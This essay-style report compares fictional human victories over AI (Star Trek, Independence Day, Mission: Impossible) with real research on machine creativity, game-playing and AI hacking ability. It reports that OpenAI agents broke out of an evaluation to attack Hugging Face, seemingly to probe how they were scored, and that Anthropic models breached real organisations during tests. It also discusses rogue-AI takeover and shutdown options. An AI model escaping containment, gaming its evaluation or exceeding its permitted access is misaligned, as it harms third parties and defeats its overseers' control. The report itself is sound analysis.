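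Changing a chatbot's response with an emotional appeal falls well short of winning it over. The effect may not outlast the conversation, and the next user may find the chatbot unchanged. The appeal also doesn't have to be sincere, so it works for a fraudster as well as for a hero. Kirk's affection for Rayna in Star Trek was real, but a chatbot responds to the words on the screen. Ava, who feigns affection for Caleb in Ex Machina, would have written a more convincing appeal than he would.

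## The machine beaten by creativity or intuition

In the *Star Trek* episode *The Ultimate Computer* (1968), Captain Kirk stops the murderous M-5 computer by appealing to its conscience, but then saves his ship with a guess about another person. According to *Star Trek Re-Watch* (Atkinson and Myers, 2010), Starfleet orders Kirk to let the M-5 run the *Enterprise* with a crew of only twenty. In a surprise drill it outfights two other ships, and Spock reports that it reacted faster than human control could have. Commodore Wesley, who commands the opposing side, then calls Kirk "Captain Dunsel", using cadet slang for a part that serves no purpose.

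In the full exercise, the M-5 treats the mock attack as real and kills hundreds of people on the other ships. After Kirk talks it into shutting down, the *Enterprise* drifts in front of Wesley, who has permission to destroy it. Kirk keeps the shields down, guessing correctly that Wesley will hold his fire. He later explains that any other commander would have followed orders, but "I knew Bob Wesley. I gambled on his humanity." McCoy adds that compassion may be what keeps men ahead of machines. Atkinson also sees a tribute to instinct, because Kirk has a bad feeling about the computer from the start, while the scientists and Starfleet are ready to accept it as a miracle.

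The plot supports this moral less well than the dialogue does. The M-5 plays the cleverest trick in the episode. When Spock and the engineer Scott try to cut it off from navigation, it reroutes its controls and leaves the old circuits looking active so that they waste their time. Within the story, this cunning can still count as human, because the M-5 takes after its inventor. Kirk's guess doesn't defeat the M-5 either, since the M-5 has already shut down.

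The episode, like stories in which creativity defeats a machine generally, is based on the claim that machines only follow instructions or rearrange what people have given them, while people can create something new.

### Lovelace's objection

The best-known version of this claim comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

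Lovelace warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine, and added that people who overrate an invention tend to undervalue it later. She accepted that somebody could make up formulas at random, set the engine to work on them and get results that nobody would otherwise have thought of, but she doubted that these would be of much practical use.

Turing replied to "Lady Lovelace's objection" in 1950. He agreed that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to believe that machines could originate anything, but said this didn't show they never could. He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by teaching.

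Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", he wrote, because he often guessed what they would do instead of working it out carefully. He thought the claim came from assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, programmers would know all their programs' results in advance. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to study its replies and predict the next one.

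This refutes the idea that a machine does only what its programmer foresaw. It doesn't show that the surprises are valuable, since a lottery machine is also unpredictable. Turing's section on learning is more useful. He proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He had tried this on a simple machine but did not consider the experiment a success.

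Large language models are closer to Turing's educated child than to Babbage's engine, but some people still raise the objection. *Human Creativity and AI* (Xie, 2025) reports that some sceptics credit any creativity an AI shows to its programmers. That view is hard to apply to a poem by a language model, because the programmers wrote none of its lines and could not have predicted them. A sceptic could more plausibly credit the millions of people who wrote the training text. But human poets also learn from other people's poems, so the sceptic needs a test that distinguishes learning from rearrangement.

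### Combining, exploring and transforming

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden offered a way to make the question more precise. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are new and valuable. An idea may be new only to the person who has it, or new in history. She distinguishes three ways of producing one:

| Kind of creativity | What happens | Human example | Computer example |
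|---|---|---|---|
| Combining | Somebody joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way | William Harvey describing the heart as a pump | JAPE, a program that writes punning riddles |
| Exploring | Somebody finds new possibilities within an accepted style or theory | Most of the work of professional artists and scientists | AARON, a program that draws and colours pictures |
| Transforming | Somebody changes the rules of the style, so that ideas become possible that were not possible before | Friedrich von Kekulé proposing that the benzene molecule is a ring, when chemists expected open chains | Karl Sims's program, which randomly alters other programs that make images |

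Boden thought that combining was the hardest of these for a computer, although it sounds the easiest. A machine can join stored concepts endlessly, but picking out the interesting combinations takes a huge amount of knowledge about the world. Macbeth's image of sleep "that knits up the ravelled sleeve of care" works because sleep mends a worried mind as a knitter mends a torn sleeve. In 2009 no AI system had a comparable stock of ideas. Language models have since learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which has removed much of that obstacle. A current model can explain why Macbeth's image is apt, but this is weak evidence that the model could have invented it, because critics have been explaining the line for centuries.

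Boden also answered the complaint that computers can do only what their programs tell them to. She wrote that if programmers could spell out exactly what they wanted, there would be no bugs, and AARON would not have outdone its own programmer, Harold Cohen, who called himself a first-class colorist and the program a world-class one.

Another objection, harder to answer, is that people have already done the most creative part of a program's work. A family of programs called BACON rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and other scientific laws from experimental data, but the researchers had instructed them to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. As Boden says, the great step in the history of physics was to ask whether mathematics describes events at all, and people had already taken that step for BACON.

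Machines have sometimes gone beyond the question they were set, though by accident. Researchers at the University of Sussex used random changes and selection to try to develop an electronic circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. They ended up with a primitive radio receiver, which picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended partly on a soldering iron that somebody had left plugged in. The result was certainly new, since nobody had asked for a radio or could have planned this one, but it took the researchers to recognise what it was.

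This fits the prediction in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (Boden, 1998) that generating new ideas would be easier for AI than evaluating them. Evaluation is simple in games, where anyone can check who won, but evaluating a poem or a choice of research problem takes judgment that is hard to write down.

### What a hunch is

Intuition seems to be a way to judge something without working it out, which is why fiction treats it as the opposite of computing. Psychologists describe it less mysteriously. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied experts who rely on it successfully. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but found that they agreed on most points. The paper cites Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory.

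Researchers estimated that a chess master can immediately recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, and that learning them takes about a decade of serious play. Good moves therefore come to mind before any calculation. Klein and his colleagues found something similar in fire commanders. They had expected them to compare two plans, but most thought of only one, suggested by experience. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't fix it. Nurses caring for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, and at first couldn't say how. Interviewers eventually identified the signs, some of them missing from the medical literature, and used them to train new nurses.

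Kahneman and Klein hold that we can trust intuitive judgments when the situation is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. A strong feeling of certainty does not show that a judgment is reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt sure of them.

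Kirk had some grounds for his hunch about what Wesley would do, since he had known him for a long time. His bad feeling about the M-5 is more doubtful, because he also feared losing his job to it and wondered himself whether he was being petty. He did have experience with such machines, though. Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *Star Trek*, a blog's retelling of the episode, lists four that he had already defeated.

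If intuition is learned recognition, a trained neural network can have something like it. A network that plays Go has learned from millions of positions which moves look promising, but can't explain why. A search then tries the moves out, much as a fire commander imagines carrying out a plan. But a commander learns from perhaps hundreds of fires, and a Go master from far fewer games than a network needs. People's ability to learn from little experience is an advantage where experience is scarce.

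A machine that only copies human judgment can also be more accurate than the people it copies. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used the results of a personality test to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg worked out a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test's eleven scales. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because people weigh the same evidence differently on different days. But the formulas could not take into account anything the test left out.

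### Anti-computer chess

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov had won their first match a year earlier. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that engineers and grandmasters had adjusted by hand. The program followed rules and had very little that resembled intuition.

In the second game Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and slowly tightened its grip on the position. Boden mentions that Kasparov found one of its moves so unlike a computer's that he accused the scientists of cheating. IBM denied it and later published the machine's records. The move had looked to Kasparov like human judgment, but the records show that Deep Blue switched to it because a longer search had lowered its score for winning the pawns.

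Players had meanwhile developed an "anti-computer" style to exploit programs' weaknesses. A program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead can't detect a danger just beyond that limit, so these players aimed for blocked positions, in which rows of pawns lock together and slow plans matter more than quick tactics. They also chose odd opening moves so that the program could not use its stored openings. Kasparov began the third game of the 1997 match by moving a pawn one square, to d3, which strong players almost never do. The game was a draw. In 2003 he beat the program X3D Fritz in a blocked position while it shuffled its pieces without a plan, and the match ended 2–2.

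For about a decade, the creativity device had some truth in it, because an imaginative person could find a kind of position that the machine misjudged. The advantage faded as computers got faster and programmers improved the scoring. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2. The leading programs have since added neural networks, which judge slow positions much better than the old formulas did. The question now is how large a handicap a person needs. Since 2024 a version of the program Leela Chess Zero, trained to start without one of its knights, has won many fast games against grandmasters with that handicap.

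### Two moves in Seoul

People expected Go to be harder for computers than chess because it has too many possible moves for a search like Deep Blue's. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, four games to one in Seoul. Each side played one famously surprising move.

AlphaGo combined neural networks with search, as KataGo does, but unlike KataGo it first learned to predict strong players' moves from a large collection of human games before improving by playing against itself.

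On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when professionals normally choose the third or fourth. Some commentators took it for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human player had about a one in 10,000 chance of playing there, but its search rated the move highly, and AlphaGo won the game. This is strong evidence that a machine trained on human examples can do more than imitate them. The program had learned from human games that people rarely play such moves, and it found through self-play and search that this one was good. In Boden's terms it was exploring, since the rules of Go and the aim of winning stayed the same.

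In the fourth game Lee was behind when, on move 78, he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. AlphaGo had given this move, too, about a one in 10,000 chance of being played, so its search had hardly looked at what might follow it. It replied badly and, according to DeepMind, did not detect that it was in trouble until about move 87. Then it played several pointless moves and resigned. Lee said afterwards that move 78 was the only move he could see. Analysts have since found a reply that would have defeated the move.

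Move 78 is the best real example of a machine beaten by creativity. Lee, under pressure, found a move that the program had rated as unlikely, and the program then played badly. But he did this only once in five games. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat the program that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Lee retired in 2019, describing AI as an opponent that could not be defeated, and by 2026 the world's best player needed a two-stone start against KataGo. Since Lee's match, a strong amateur has beaten Go programs with the ring trick, but another program discovered it.

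People have also learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed people, the professionals made better decisions and more often tried moves nobody had played before in the same situation. The players were evidently still capable of originality, and seeing the machines play gave them new ideas.

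### Ten unrelated words

Psychologists often test creativity by measuring divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an object such as a rope. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Software measures how far apart the words are, based on how differently people use them in large collections of text. "Cat" is much farther from "algebra" than from "dog", for example.

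*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 did better than 96% of people on the ten-word task when it always chose the most likely next word. GPT-3.5 scored above the human average. Allowing more randomness in word choice raised the scores of every model except GPT-4, but made the results less stable.

In a much larger comparison, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested several models and 100,000 people on the same task. GPT-4 again beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model, and the top tenth scored higher still. The journal version appeared in 2026, but the models it tested are older.

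Humans have won some other comparisons and machines have won others. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and lists common weaknesses, including small samples, paid online participants and reliance on a single task. It argues that comparing "humans" with "machines" is too crude, and so tests more and less creative people as separate groups. A model that outperforms unmotivated participants may still do worse than a novelist.

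There is also some doubt about what the ten-word task measures. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that it captures mainly novelty. The paper compares the models with two programs that nobody would call creative. One picks random words from a dictionary, and the other is designed to exploit the scoring method. Random words are usually unrelated, so a high score doesn't require imagination. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) notes that creative work also involves selecting and refining ideas. Boden expected machines to find these parts hardest, and a list of ten words does not test them.

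### Good ideas that are all the same

Scoring one answer at a time also misses how often GPT-4 repeats itself. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, "microscope" appeared in about 70% of GPT-4's lists, while the most common word among the people, "car", appeared in under 2%. Each list could earn a good score, but a thousand lists from GPT-4 would contain far fewer ideas than a thousand lists from different people.

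*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) gave several models the same prompts, including one asking for uses of a rope in phrases of one to five words. The study put every answer into the form "A potential use of the rope is ..." so that differences in layout would not be mistaken for differences in ideas. As the title indicates, the models tended to give similar answers, while people's answers varied more.

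The same narrowing affects people who use AI for help. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Other participants rated the stories written with up to five AI ideas about 8% more novel than the unaided ones. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more than the unaided ones did.

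Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) re-examined an experiment in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. They found that nine participants who had used ChatGPT, working separately, gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In the group without AI, every idea was different.

These results support the view that humans have an advantage as a group. A model may produce a better idea than most individuals would, but give nearly the same idea to everyone who asks. The similarity may be partly fixable. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, which probably favours safe choices, and a user can ask for a hundred different ideas in one conversation instead of asking for one idea a hundred times.

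### Mathematics and open questions

Mathematics is a harder test of originality than brainstorming, because an open problem has no answer for a model to recall. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many unsolved, and they have become a popular target for AI.

The first big claim came in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. It became an embarrassment when Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. This was still useful as a literature search. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported a better case, problem 728, which AI tools had solved more or less on their own after some feedback on a first attempt.

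The claims have since become much larger. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, the proof checker, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement, so people still have to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims, that nobody had proved it before, and that it matters. If even a modest share of the manuscripts pass these checks, it will no longer be reasonable to say that machines can't produce new mathematics.

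Research without such a clear test has gone less well. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, whose findings the agents could not look up. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

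Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have affected how they saw another approach. The result still fits the pattern in games and mathematics. AI systems have been best at finding new things where a program can check success, as with a won game or a formal proof, and worse where somebody has to decide what is worth finding out and whether the evidence is convincing. It is uncertain how long this will last, since agents have been improving quickly and the study tested models from mid-2026.

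### Whether originality wins a fight

A fight usually has a clear measure of success, so it resembles Go more than open-ended research. The M-5 wins its first drill through speed and good tactics before anyone on the bridge has time to think of a response. Deep Blue did not need intuition to beat Kasparov. Human judgment about which questions are worth asking could matter a great deal over years of scientific competition, but it would not help a crew that has already lost control of its ship.

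The variety of human ideas is more promising. If many people attacked a machine in different ways, one of them might find a weakness shared by all its copies. That strategy requires many attempts and surviving the failed ones, whereas Kirk has one ship and a few minutes. The machine's operators can also learn from each attempt, or use several different models so that one weakness doesn't affect them all. Anti-computer chess worked for about ten years, but DeepMind left Go players no such period after move 78.

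Kirk's successful guess about Wesley did not depend on originality either, since he was predicting a friend's behavior from knowledge that the M-5 lacked. Nobody has tested whether present AI systems could match a close friend at this, and people may have an advantage for as long as what they know about their friends stays private. The M-5 had already used a crew member's personnel file to choose a landing party, so Starfleet could presumably have given it Wesley's file too.

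## The virus uploaded at the last minute

Kirk's gamble on Wesley depends on knowing a friend. In a weak-point story, someone only needs the skill and courage to find the weak point and reach it before time runs out.

### Three viruses that work and two that don't

*Independence Day* (1996) set the pattern, though it has no AI in it. Stob's virus era was then about ten years old. Aliens burn the world's great cities from saucers 15 miles wide, which force fields protect even against a nuclear missile. David Levinson, a satellite engineer, helps to write a virus. He and a Marine pilot fly to the mothership in an alien fighter that the American government has hidden since it crashed in 1947, and they upload the virus, which turns off the saucers' shields. The saucers are still hard to destroy. The pilots defending the American base run out of ammunition, and one of them has to crash his jet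 into a saucer's main weapon before anybody learns to aim there.

In *I, Robot* (2004), VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer, concludes that people will destroy themselves if left alone. It uses its network link to the newest household robots to put whole cities under curfew. Detective Del Spooner fights his way into its core and injects it with nanites, microscopic machines that destroy a robot's brain, and every robot immediately goes back to normal. The manufacturer's own laboratory keeps the nanites for disposing of faulty robots, so they are close to an official off switch.

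*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) has the most elaborate version. The Entity, an AI loose in the world's networks, is taking over the nuclear arsenals one by one and wants to shelter from the coming war in a digital bunker in South Africa. The hacker Luther Stickell has written malware called the Poison Pill. The secret agent Ethan Hunt dives to a wrecked Russian submarine for a module that, combined with the pill, will fool the Entity into entering a portable drive instead of the bunker's computers. A villain steals the pill, and Hunt takes it back by climbing onto his biplane in flight. Hunt connects the module and the pill while parachuting down, and a former thief named Grace traps the Entity just before the missiles launch.

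*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) uses the virus plot against the heroes. A virus is spreading through computers around the world, and the American military switches on Skynet, its new AI, to remove it, but the virus is Skynet itself. John Connor and Kate Brewster race to a mountain bunker to blow up what John believes is Skynet's core, but find only an old fallout shelter, where Kate's father sent them so that they would survive. Skynet has no core, because it is software running on connected computers all over the planet, and the nuclear war begins.

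*Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, a comedy released in American cinemas in February 2026, also ends without an easy victory. A man from the future, on his 117th attempt, recruits strangers in a Los Angeles diner to install safety protocols in an AI before it becomes sentient. One of the strangers, Ingrid, installs the protocols and the group celebrates, but the AI has tricked them. The man goes back in time with a new plan to infect the entire human race with Ingrid's allergy to electronics.

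### What has to be true

A virus can save the world at the last minute only if several things are true:

- The machine exists in one place, or at least depends on one place.
- It does not notice its own flaw, or can't repair it.
- People are better than the machine at breaking into computers.
- There is time for one last attempt.

Screenwriters know these are weak spots. The Entity exists everywhere at once, so the script has to give it a reason to move into a single box. A time machine gives the man in the diner his last attempt and the 116 before it.

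None of the four concerns the machine's mind. A virus would work equally well on an AI that loved poetry and on the software of a power station. The device therefore flatters its audience differently from endings in which a paradox, love or a hunch defeats the machine. The winners here are an engineer with a degree from MIT, a brilliant hacker and a man who hangs off aeroplanes, and what the audience can take pride in is human technical skill and daring. (*I, Robot* hedges its bets. Spooner gets his chance because Sonny, a robot that can feel, winks at him to show that he is only pretending to side with VIKI.)

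The virus plot depends on facts about computers, such as where the AI runs and which side is better at attacking the other. Examples of AI systems writing kind letters or inventing good moves at Go therefore cannot refute it.

### Why show the heroes the weak point?

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, criticized this kind of plot in *Not Built to Think About AI*. He argues that an AI trying to prove a theorem or produce as much oil as possible would neither love nor hate people. But it could use their atoms for something else, and they would threaten almost any goal it had because they would probably resist. A superhuman AI would therefore get rid of them as fast as possible, and not in a way that "exposes its critical weakness to an intrepid team of heroes". Muehlhauser expects such an attack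 to be sudden, worldwide and hard to counter. Like Bostrom, he thinks films show winnable fights because stories need them, and he writes that *The Lord of the Rings* would have sold fewer copies if Frodo had dropped the ring into the volcano from the back of a giant eagle.

Muehlhauser's argument seems right about weak points. An AI that knew of a fatal flaw in itself and could plan ahead would deal with it before starting a war. His claim about extermination is easier to dispute, because it assumes that the AI pursues its goal without limit and that killing everybody is easier than bargaining with them or working around them. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations and make its chips would lose both by killing them. Muehlhauser was also writing about a superhuman machine, so his argument doesn't cover a merely capable one, which might act too early or have no plan at all.

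Muehlhauser also mentions that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, which makes the heroes' plans seem more likely to work. Hunt's team must find the submarine, bring up the module, recover the pill, defuse a nuclear bomb in the bunker, join the two parts and close the trap at the right moment. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the whole plan would work about one time in four.

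### Who is better at breaking in

The same arithmetic applies to a machine that attacks people. Breaking into a company's network takes a long series of steps, and one failure can end the attempt. An attacker who had one try at each step and a 90% chance of success would get through 32 steps about 3% of the time. For years this protected networks from AI systems that could do parts of a hacker's job but not all of it.

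The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. An agent can retry a failed step, so these results don't measure how reliable it was at any single step.

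The simulated network was an easy target in some ways. It had no defenders watching it, and agents faced no penalty for behaviour that would have set off an alarm in a real company. The institute therefore did not claim that the model could defeat a well-protected organisation.

OpenAI made a stronger claim about one of its own models in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, when it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, reserves that level for a model that could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", one level lower, only seven months before. The rating is the company's own judgement, and a developer may have reasons to exaggerate or understate its model's power. OpenAI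 did accept limits on its own product, giving the full abilities only to a small group of testers and making the public version refuse advanced hacking requests.

In 1996 it was safe to assume that people were better than machines at hacking, but that is now doubtful. The best human specialists may still do things that no model can, but they are few, and they increasingly work with AI tools. A present-day Levinson would probably ask a language model to help write his virus, so if it worked, the success would not be due to human skill alone.

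The virus is easier to believe in *Independence Day* than in films about AI. The film's aliens are telepathic and may never have had a rival who wanted to break into their computers, so they could plausibly have built spaceships without any computer security. A language model, by contrast, has learned from text that includes decades of writing about viruses.

### Whether the machine would find the flaw

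An AI that is good at finding flaws in other people's software can also look for them in the software that runs it. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If the Entity had this ability, the hackers' best chance would be a flaw that it had not found yet.

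In the films, Levinson's virus and the Poison Pill attack software, where a mistake can often be fixed by changing a few lines once it is found. Weaknesses in what a network has learned are much harder to remove, as the half-successful repairs to KataGo showed, so a machine could identify one and still be unable to fix it.

Viruses do sometimes work as they do in films. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium, by most estimates, though Iran replaced them. The centrifuges' control systems were not connected to the internet, so somebody probably carried the program in on a USB stick. It showed the operators normal readings while it damaged the machines. But its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, knew the precise equipment they were attacking and had years to prepare, whereas Levinson in *Independence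 Day* has a captured ship to study and about a day.

### The off switch

The strongest defence of the weak-point plot device is that present AI systems do have weak points, which their owners control. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, usually in data centres that use as much electricity as a town, and a company that runs a model there can stop it without a virus.

A real test of this came in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

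Here is how long it took people to respond:

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses that somebody has attacked it |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

The victim's staff and the operator's staff contained the agents, which did not take over anything comparable to a nuclear arsenal. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks. The incident is evidence against the view that a rogue AI could not be stopped.

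But OpenAI discovered who was behind the attack nine days after it started, when it had already been over for a week. Other cases took longer to discover. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, with some of the breaches dating back to April. No hero could have acted at the last minute in either case, because the people in charge did not know that anything was happening.

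The agents' aims also made them easier to stop. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. That goal doesn't require an agent to survive, hide or spread copies of itself, whereas Skynet and the Entity do all three. The agents' tens of thousands of messages also made their activity hard to hide. Muehlhauser's careful machine would behave differently, but we can't judge from this incident whether such a machine is likely, because an AI that hid well enough would not appear in anyone's report.

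### An AI with no core

Owning the data centre does not help once copies of a model are running elsewhere. Anyone with the file of numbers that makes up a model, and enough suitable chips, can run it. Developers of "open-weight" models publish this file and cannot recall it. In September 2026, the strongest open-weight models were weaker than the best private ones but far stronger than the private models of a few years earlier.

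Copies in many places can still share a single flaw. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights in many countries. This is the closest real-life parallel to the droid army that shuts down all at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to restart many machines by hand, which took days. An AI running on a mixture of systems would be less vulnerable to such a flaw, and any computer switched off or disconnected at the time would be unaffected.

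In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined three drastic measures governments could take against an AI that had already spread around the world.

| Option | How it would work | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear weapons exploded high above the Earth damage electronics below | It would take dozens of explosions to cover one large country. Power, water and hospitals would fail, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack. |
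| Global internet shutdown | Governments and network operators cut the connections between computers | Nobody controls the whole internet, which can route traffic around gaps. The shutdown would hurt the economy and the people fighting the AI, while copies already in place could keep running. |
| Specialised software | Simple self-copying programs take up the computing power the AI needs, or another AI hunts it down | Somebody would have to build it in advance. It might lose, and it could itself get out of control. |

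Vermeer found that all three would do serious damage or carry serious risks and that none would reliably work, so he emphasised prevention and preparation. The study covers only these technical measures. Governments could also seize data centres or cut off chip supplies, which might work against an AI that needs a lot of scarce hardware.

The specialised software is the closest thing in the study to the Poison Pill, and the least destructive of the three. Its makers would have to finish and test it before anyone needed it, then decide to release it while still unsure how far the AI had spread. The work would be slow, and programmers and officials would have to do the hard part years before an emergency.

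## What a fictional defeat is evidence of

No AI has yet spread around the world out of control, so the RAND study of ways to stop a rogue AI had no past case to draw on. Films and stories offer dozens of invented ones. People cite these when they discuss what AI might do, so it matters how much, if anything, we can reasonably infer from the machines' defeats.

### Remembering a film as if it had happened

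Eliezer Yudkowsky named the mistake of generalizing from fictional evidence in a 2007 essay. He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Some people defended the comparison, arguing that starting from the films did no harm because nobody was claiming they were true.

Yudkowsky answered that even the most careful science fiction writers are storytellers first, and that a good story has to meet different requirements from a good forecast. One resulting distortion is Bostrom's good-story bias, which a person who knew about it could try to correct for, perhaps by giving heroic endings less credit. Yudkowsky thought this would not be enough, because stories also lack the probabilities that every honest forecast has. He showed this with a parody in which a space hero carries a titanium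 sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A real author has to choose one weapon. The characters may not know what will happen next, but the author cannot write "I don't know" and has to follow a single path, down to the color of somebody's earrings.

*An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991) supports this with the account of a writer who had been publishing science fiction since 1928. Williamson's first published piece was an editorial that presented the genre as futurology, a way of testing ideas before scientists got to them, though he granted that he had perhaps overdone the point. He began a story with an abstract theme, then built the plot out of whatever appealed to his imagination. While writing, he found what he felt more important than what he thought. That is a sensible way to write fiction, but stories written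 this way are not estimates of how likely their events are.

The details also hide how much a story assumes. Yudkowsky measured this in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds in favor of an idea. Suppose that a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* needs 100 bits before it is as likely as not. After 98 bits, the odds are still 1 to 4 against it, but ten more bits would make them 256 to 1 in favor. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth considering, and anyone who starts with "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped that step. "Could a paradox stop a hostile AI?" sounds like a simple question, but it also assumes that there is one machine, that it is an enemy, and that it will stay to listen.

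Yudkowsky argued that people can treat a film as evidence even if they don't believe it will come true. He acknowledged that people did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But when he proposed building a very smart AI, people would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. They treated the film as a historical case that might repeat itself.

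Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same. Someone had argued that connecting brains to computers would not increase intelligence much, citing a traveller in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who had the most advanced technology but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the traveller had been crippled by losing most of his hardware, then realised that the traveller did not exist. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's best guess about the future.

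The same correction applies to the endings in this report. "Kirk talked Landru to death" means only that a scriptwriter in the 1960s decided that Kirk would succeed.

### The weight of one happy ending

A scriptwriter's decision can still be evidence if writers decide differently depending on what machines are really like. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how strong that evidence is. It multiplies the odds of the belief by the likelihood ratio, which is how often we would see such an ending if the belief were true, divided by how often we would see it if the belief were false.

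Suppose writers let humans beat an AI in a particular way, such as with a paradox, in 90% of stories if that method would work in reality and in 85% if it wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 85, or about 1.06. Somebody who thought it 50% likely that the method would work should raise that to about 51% after reading one story in which the humans win.

| What the reader sees | Chance if people can beat AI this way | Chance if they can't | Likelihood ratio | A belief of 50% becomes |
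|---|---|---|---|---|
| A story in which people win | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% |
| A story in which people lose | 10% | 15% | 0.67 | 40% |

These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. The result depends on the gap between them. If writers let the humans win in 90% of stories when the belief is true but only 45% when it is false, one human victory would raise the belief from 50% to 67%. A gap that large would require writers to know the truth about machines and base their endings on it. *I, Mudd*'s writers had no intelligent machine to observe, so even five points may be too high an estimate. Science fiction's famous successes are weak evidence for a wider gap, because readers remember that Jules Verne got the travel time to the Moon roughly right and forget the gravity-blocking material in H. G. Wells's version of the trip.

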